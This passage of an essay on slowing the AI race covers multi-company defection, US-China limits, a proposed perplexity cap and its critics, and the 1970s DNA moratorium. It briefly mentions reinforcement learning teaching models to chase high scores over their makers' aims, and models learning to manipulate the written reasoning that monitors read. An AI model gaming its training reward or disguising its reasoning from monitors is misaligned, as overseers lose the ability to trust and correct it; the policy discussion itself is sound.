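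A pause after an accident falls short of an agreement to slow development. On 16 September, TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* complained that no executive who had endorsed a slower pace had said which model it would delay. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra within two weeks, but it did so because the model had failed the company's tests, and no competitor promised to wait in return.

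Unlike the game, the real race has more than two companies, and one defector can be enough to restart it. If each of six companies independently has a 90% chance of keeping a bargain, the chance that all six keep it is only 53%. The companies are also unequal. Pacing lets the leader stay ahead, while a company that is behind gives up its chance to catch up and may want something in exchange.

The table leaves out the public, which would share in any disaster. A pact might also hurt the public, which competition law normally protects by stopping rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Huamani and Chan reported that Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, wrote in reply to Amodei's essay that a small group of commercially aligned companies should not write the rules behind an antitrust waiver. His own company would be outside that group, but the objection is a good one.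 A government could address it by setting the limit itself and applying it to everyone.

### The United States and China

The two governments face a similar choice, but no higher authority can fine either of them, so the penalty for being detected has to come from retaliation. Each fears military defeat as well as lost profits. This doesn't change the condition that pd must be at least 1, but it makes a wrong guess about the other side much more harmful.

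Amodei ranked the agreements countries might reach, from easiest to hardest. The easiest would be a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons, followed by testing models before release, possibly through a global standards body. A "speed limit" on AI that improves itself would be harder, and a limit on the overall rate of AI development would be hardest. He argued for the speed limit on the grounds that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" sacrifices little strategic advantage. The game supports this argument. If a country gains only 0.2 by breaking a mild limit, instead of 1, then pd has to reach only 0.2, and even weak inspections might sustain the agreement.

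He compared such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles. American and Soviet satellites could count missile silos, but a data centre training a forbidden model looks much the same from above as one answering customers' questions, and satellites can't photograph a better algorithm at all. p will be low until inspectors can enter the buildings or chips can report what they are doing.

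Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute called the necessary coordination "highly unrealistic" in the current state of the world. She suggested domestic measures, such as holding companies responsible for the risks their models pose and limiting their access to electricity and water. A government could use liability to raise d for companies without waiting for China, but it may not want to if it thinks it is in a race.

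The effect on the race also depends on which warning a government hears. If it hears that superintelligence will decide the balance of power, it has a reason to get there first, which is how Chalmers's audience at West Point reasoned. But if it hears that nobody can control superintelligence, it and its rivals have a reason to talk, because no country would gain anything by building it first.

### A limit on perplexity

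An inspector also needs something to measure. In July, Pachocki and Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which said that the tools for pacing did not exist. In the autumn they began arguing publicly about what one of those tools should be.

On 22 November Pachocki proposed "common limits" that developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor their models better, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. He would base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads text in pieces called tokens, usually words or parts of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. If it gives probabilities p₁ to pₙ to the n tokens that actually come next, then

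perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Suppose a text has three tokens and a model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, so the perplexity is 4, and the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gives each token a probability of 1/2 has a perplexity of 2. Lower scores are better, so a limit would forbid models whose perplexity is too low.

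OpenAI published logarithms of perplexity, also called pretraining loss. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to 2.1 for the latest of these models. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that OpenAI's score had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year since. Going from 0.76 to 0.69, the middle of Pachocki's range, would take just over three years at the old rate and less than six months at the new one.

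The acceleration may be partly an illusion. OpenAI tested its models on a small sample of its own code, and the philosopher Toby Ord worried that its method of measurement had produced the shape of the curve, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026). Outsiders can't repeat the test because the code is private.

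Altman and Greg Brockman took up the proposal on 30 November. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. Their two principles were that limits on how far AI may exceed people can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and that a company should show it has enough safeguards before passing a limit. They called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". As Constantin pointed out, they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it. In terms of the game, they described what pacing means but gave no values for p or d.

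Four days later, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and said he was eager to work on shared measures. But he thought perplexity had serious drawbacks as a limit. Perplexity doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever earned a good score. A limit would also push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to get a high score instead of doing what its makers wanted. And companies could look for better ways to train models while the limit held.

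The record supports Kaplan's first objection. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability, a gap due mostly to reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz found little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. If companies had agreed in 2023 to stop just beyond GPT-4's loss, OpenAI could still have made most of the progress it made by the end of 2025. A limit adopted now would restrict companies more, because pretraining is improving again.

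Vladimir Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimated how much a cap would slow progress. Among open-weight models with equally good pretraining, capability scores rose about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the same were true of the leading companies, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress, which would roughly cancel the doubling that METR found at Anthropic. But Ivanov was not sure that the result would carry over, and companies would surely move researchers and chips to the parts of training that the cap did not restrict.

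Companies could also game the measure. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a hypothetical company that trains a model never to output the letter Z. The model gives any text containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite and it passes every limit, though it is hardly less capable. A change in how a company divides text into tokens would be harder to spot. Suppose a model scores 0.8 per token on a text of 100 tokens, for a total of 80. If the company divides the same text into 80 longer tokens and the total stays the same, the score rises to 1.0, slightly worse than GPT-3.5's, though the model is just as capable. An auditor could correct for this by dividing the total by the number of characters instead.

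Larsen and colleagues are more worried about progress that companies make but don't use. Researchers could keep improving their algorithms under a cap, and if one company broke the cap, or everyone lifted it, capabilities could jump to nearly where they would have been without it. They think existing pretrained models may already be good enough to produce a superhuman AI researcher through later training alone. They still support the proposal if a reasonable third party judges compliance, because even a temporary delay gives people more time, and amending a flawed standard is easier than creating a new one.

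Pachocki's September essay suggests another argument for limiting pretraining. OpenAI monitors its models mainly by reading the reasoning they write down while they work. As pretraining improves, models can do more without writing anything down, so a monitor sees less. If a limit on pretraining pushes a company towards reinforcement learning, its models' extra ability still comes partly through written reasoning that people can read. This weakens Kaplan's objection but doesn't remove it, because Pachocki also reports that models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning.

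Perplexity has one clear advantage over the computing thresholds in the European and American laws, because it would still fall if better algorithms produced a stronger model without exceeding those thresholds. The most useful limit would probably combine perplexity with tests of the finished model's abilities and a record of how much research AI is doing, so that if a company gamed one measure, another would reveal it.

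### When fear is a reason to build

Another cause of the race is that some of the people who took the warnings about superintelligence most seriously decided to build it themselves.

People who feared superintelligence, or at least took it seriously, helped finance DeepMind, one of the first companies that set out to build it. Shane Legg, a co-founder, wrote his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence, and in 2011 he called AI "my number 1 risk for this century". The *New York Times* reported in 2023 that Yudkowsky had introduced Legg and Hassabis, both speakers at the 2010 Singularity Summit, to Thiel at a party at Thiel's house. Thiel, Jaan Tallinn and Elon Musk all invested in DeepMind. Musk said in 2014 that he had wanted to keep an eye on AI, not to make a profit.

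Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, which gave others something new to fear. In a May 2015 email, later made public in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman told Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". That December the two men announced OpenAI, together with Brockman and others. In 2021 Amodei and several colleagues, who had left OpenAI partly over its approach to safety, founded Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic were both meant to make the race safer, but each also added a competitor to it.

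Altman himself made this connection in February 2023, when he tweeted that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to accelerate AGI. He said Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding and had been "critical in the decision to start openai". Altman may have enjoyed teasing a critic, so the tweet is weak evidence that Yudkowsky did more than anyone else. But the email is good evidence that the founders were partly motivated by fear of a rival's AI, because it was private and written before OpenAI existed. They were surely also motivated by ambition, curiosity and the hope of profit.

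The usual reply is that somebody else would have built the technology anyway. In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever gave two reasons for building superintelligence despite the risks. They expected it to make the world much better, and they thought stopping it would be difficult and risky because it was getting cheaper to build and more people were joining the effort every year.

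Much of the history supports this. The neural network that set off the boom in 2012 came from Geoffrey Hinton's group at the University of Toronto, which was trying to recognise objects in photographs. In 2017, Google researchers who wanted better machine translation published the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Facebook opened an AI laboratory under Yann LeCun, who thinks fears of superintelligence are misplaced. None of these projects depended on the Singularity Summits. Pachocki also writes that progress in algorithms tends to follow access to computing power, which was getting cheaper for everyone.

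Nobody knows when the public race would have begun without OpenAI, but it might have been a year or several years later. Google had capable chatbots before November 2022 but had not released them widely, and it hurried out its own product after ChatGPT appeared. Even a two-year delay would have helped safety researchers if they had used it. The debate influenced who built powerful AI and may have made it arrive sooner, but someone would probably have built it anyway.

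The argument that "someone else would have done it" also helps make itself true, because each company that acts on it gives the others a reason to think that stopping alone is useless. OpenAI tried to escape this in its 2018 charter by promising to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first. But OpenAI kept the right to decide when a project qualified.

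Founders who worry about AI may still be better than founders who don't. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Legg and Amodei, published a method for training AI on people's judgements of its behaviour. This safety research made models better behaved and also easier to sell. Companies now use the method to make models follow instructions, and Pachocki calls it "key to training early AI assistants".

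Fear of AI can also be a direct reason to develop it faster. Pachocki's strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is that people will need them for defence against other AI, for example to find and repair security flaws before attackers exploit them. He adds that this must not become an excuse for recklessness. The defensive benefit is real, but any company can claim it, and a warning about a rival's dangerous AI makes the claim more persuasive.

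### How biologists managed to stop

In the 1970s, scientists who feared the risks of combining DNA from different organisms persuaded one another to stop some of that work. In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacterium escaped and spread, and Berg postponed the experiment. Two years later other researchers found an easier way to combine DNA, which made such experiments possible in many more laboratories.

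In July 1974, Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join bacterial DNA to DNA from animal viruses. Berg later wrote that researchers everywhere respected the moratorium. In February 1975, about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar and agreed to replace it with precautions that grew stricter with the estimated risk. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the precautions into detailed guidelines in June 1976.

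The guidelines required safer laboratories for riskier experiments, and many of these experiments also had to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The guidelines banned the most dangerous experiments. When the feared accidents did not happen, the NIH began to relax the rules in 1978. Congress had meanwhile considered more than a dozen bills on the subject and passed none.

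Three conditions made this possible. Only a limited number of laboratories had the skills and materials, and their leaders knew one another. Most American researchers relied on the NIH for money, so the threat of losing a grant was serious. The letter also named particular experiments, so biologists could tell whether their planned work was allowed.

The game suggests a fourth condition, that no one can benefit from breaking the rule in secret. Academic biologists were rewarded for publishing, which would have revealed that they had broken the rule, but an AI company can benefit from a forbidden model by using it privately for research. The temptation was also smaller in 1974, because the first pause lasted only seven months and hardly any companies stood to profit.

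Even so, rivalry soon strained the rules. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing a group at Harvard to copy the insulin gene, used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet approved. The team said it destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier. *Science* revealed the breach months later. Competition to build superintelligence will strain safety rules far more, because the prize is much larger than a single gene.

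AI nearly meets the first condition. Six American companies signed the September accord, and few others can train models as capable, though Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows how quickly the number can grow. AI lacks a common funder, because investors and customers pay for the research, but a common supplier might partly take the funder's place. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes most of the best AI chips, and every large data centre needs a connection to an electricity grid. A government could make chip sales or grid connections conditional on inspections, as the NIH made grants conditional on its guidelines. However, the chipmaker and the grid would lose sales, and China is building its own supply.

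Naming a specific hazard would be the easiest step. A researcher can't tell whether today's experiment will lead to superintelligence, but can decide not to let an AI system design and train its successor without human approval. Kaplan writes that recursive self-improvement without human oversight must be avoided, and Pachocki wants people to remain part of the process. The two could start by writing a letter like Berg's that lists the training runs their companies will postpone and asks Google, Meta and the Chinese laboratories to do the same.
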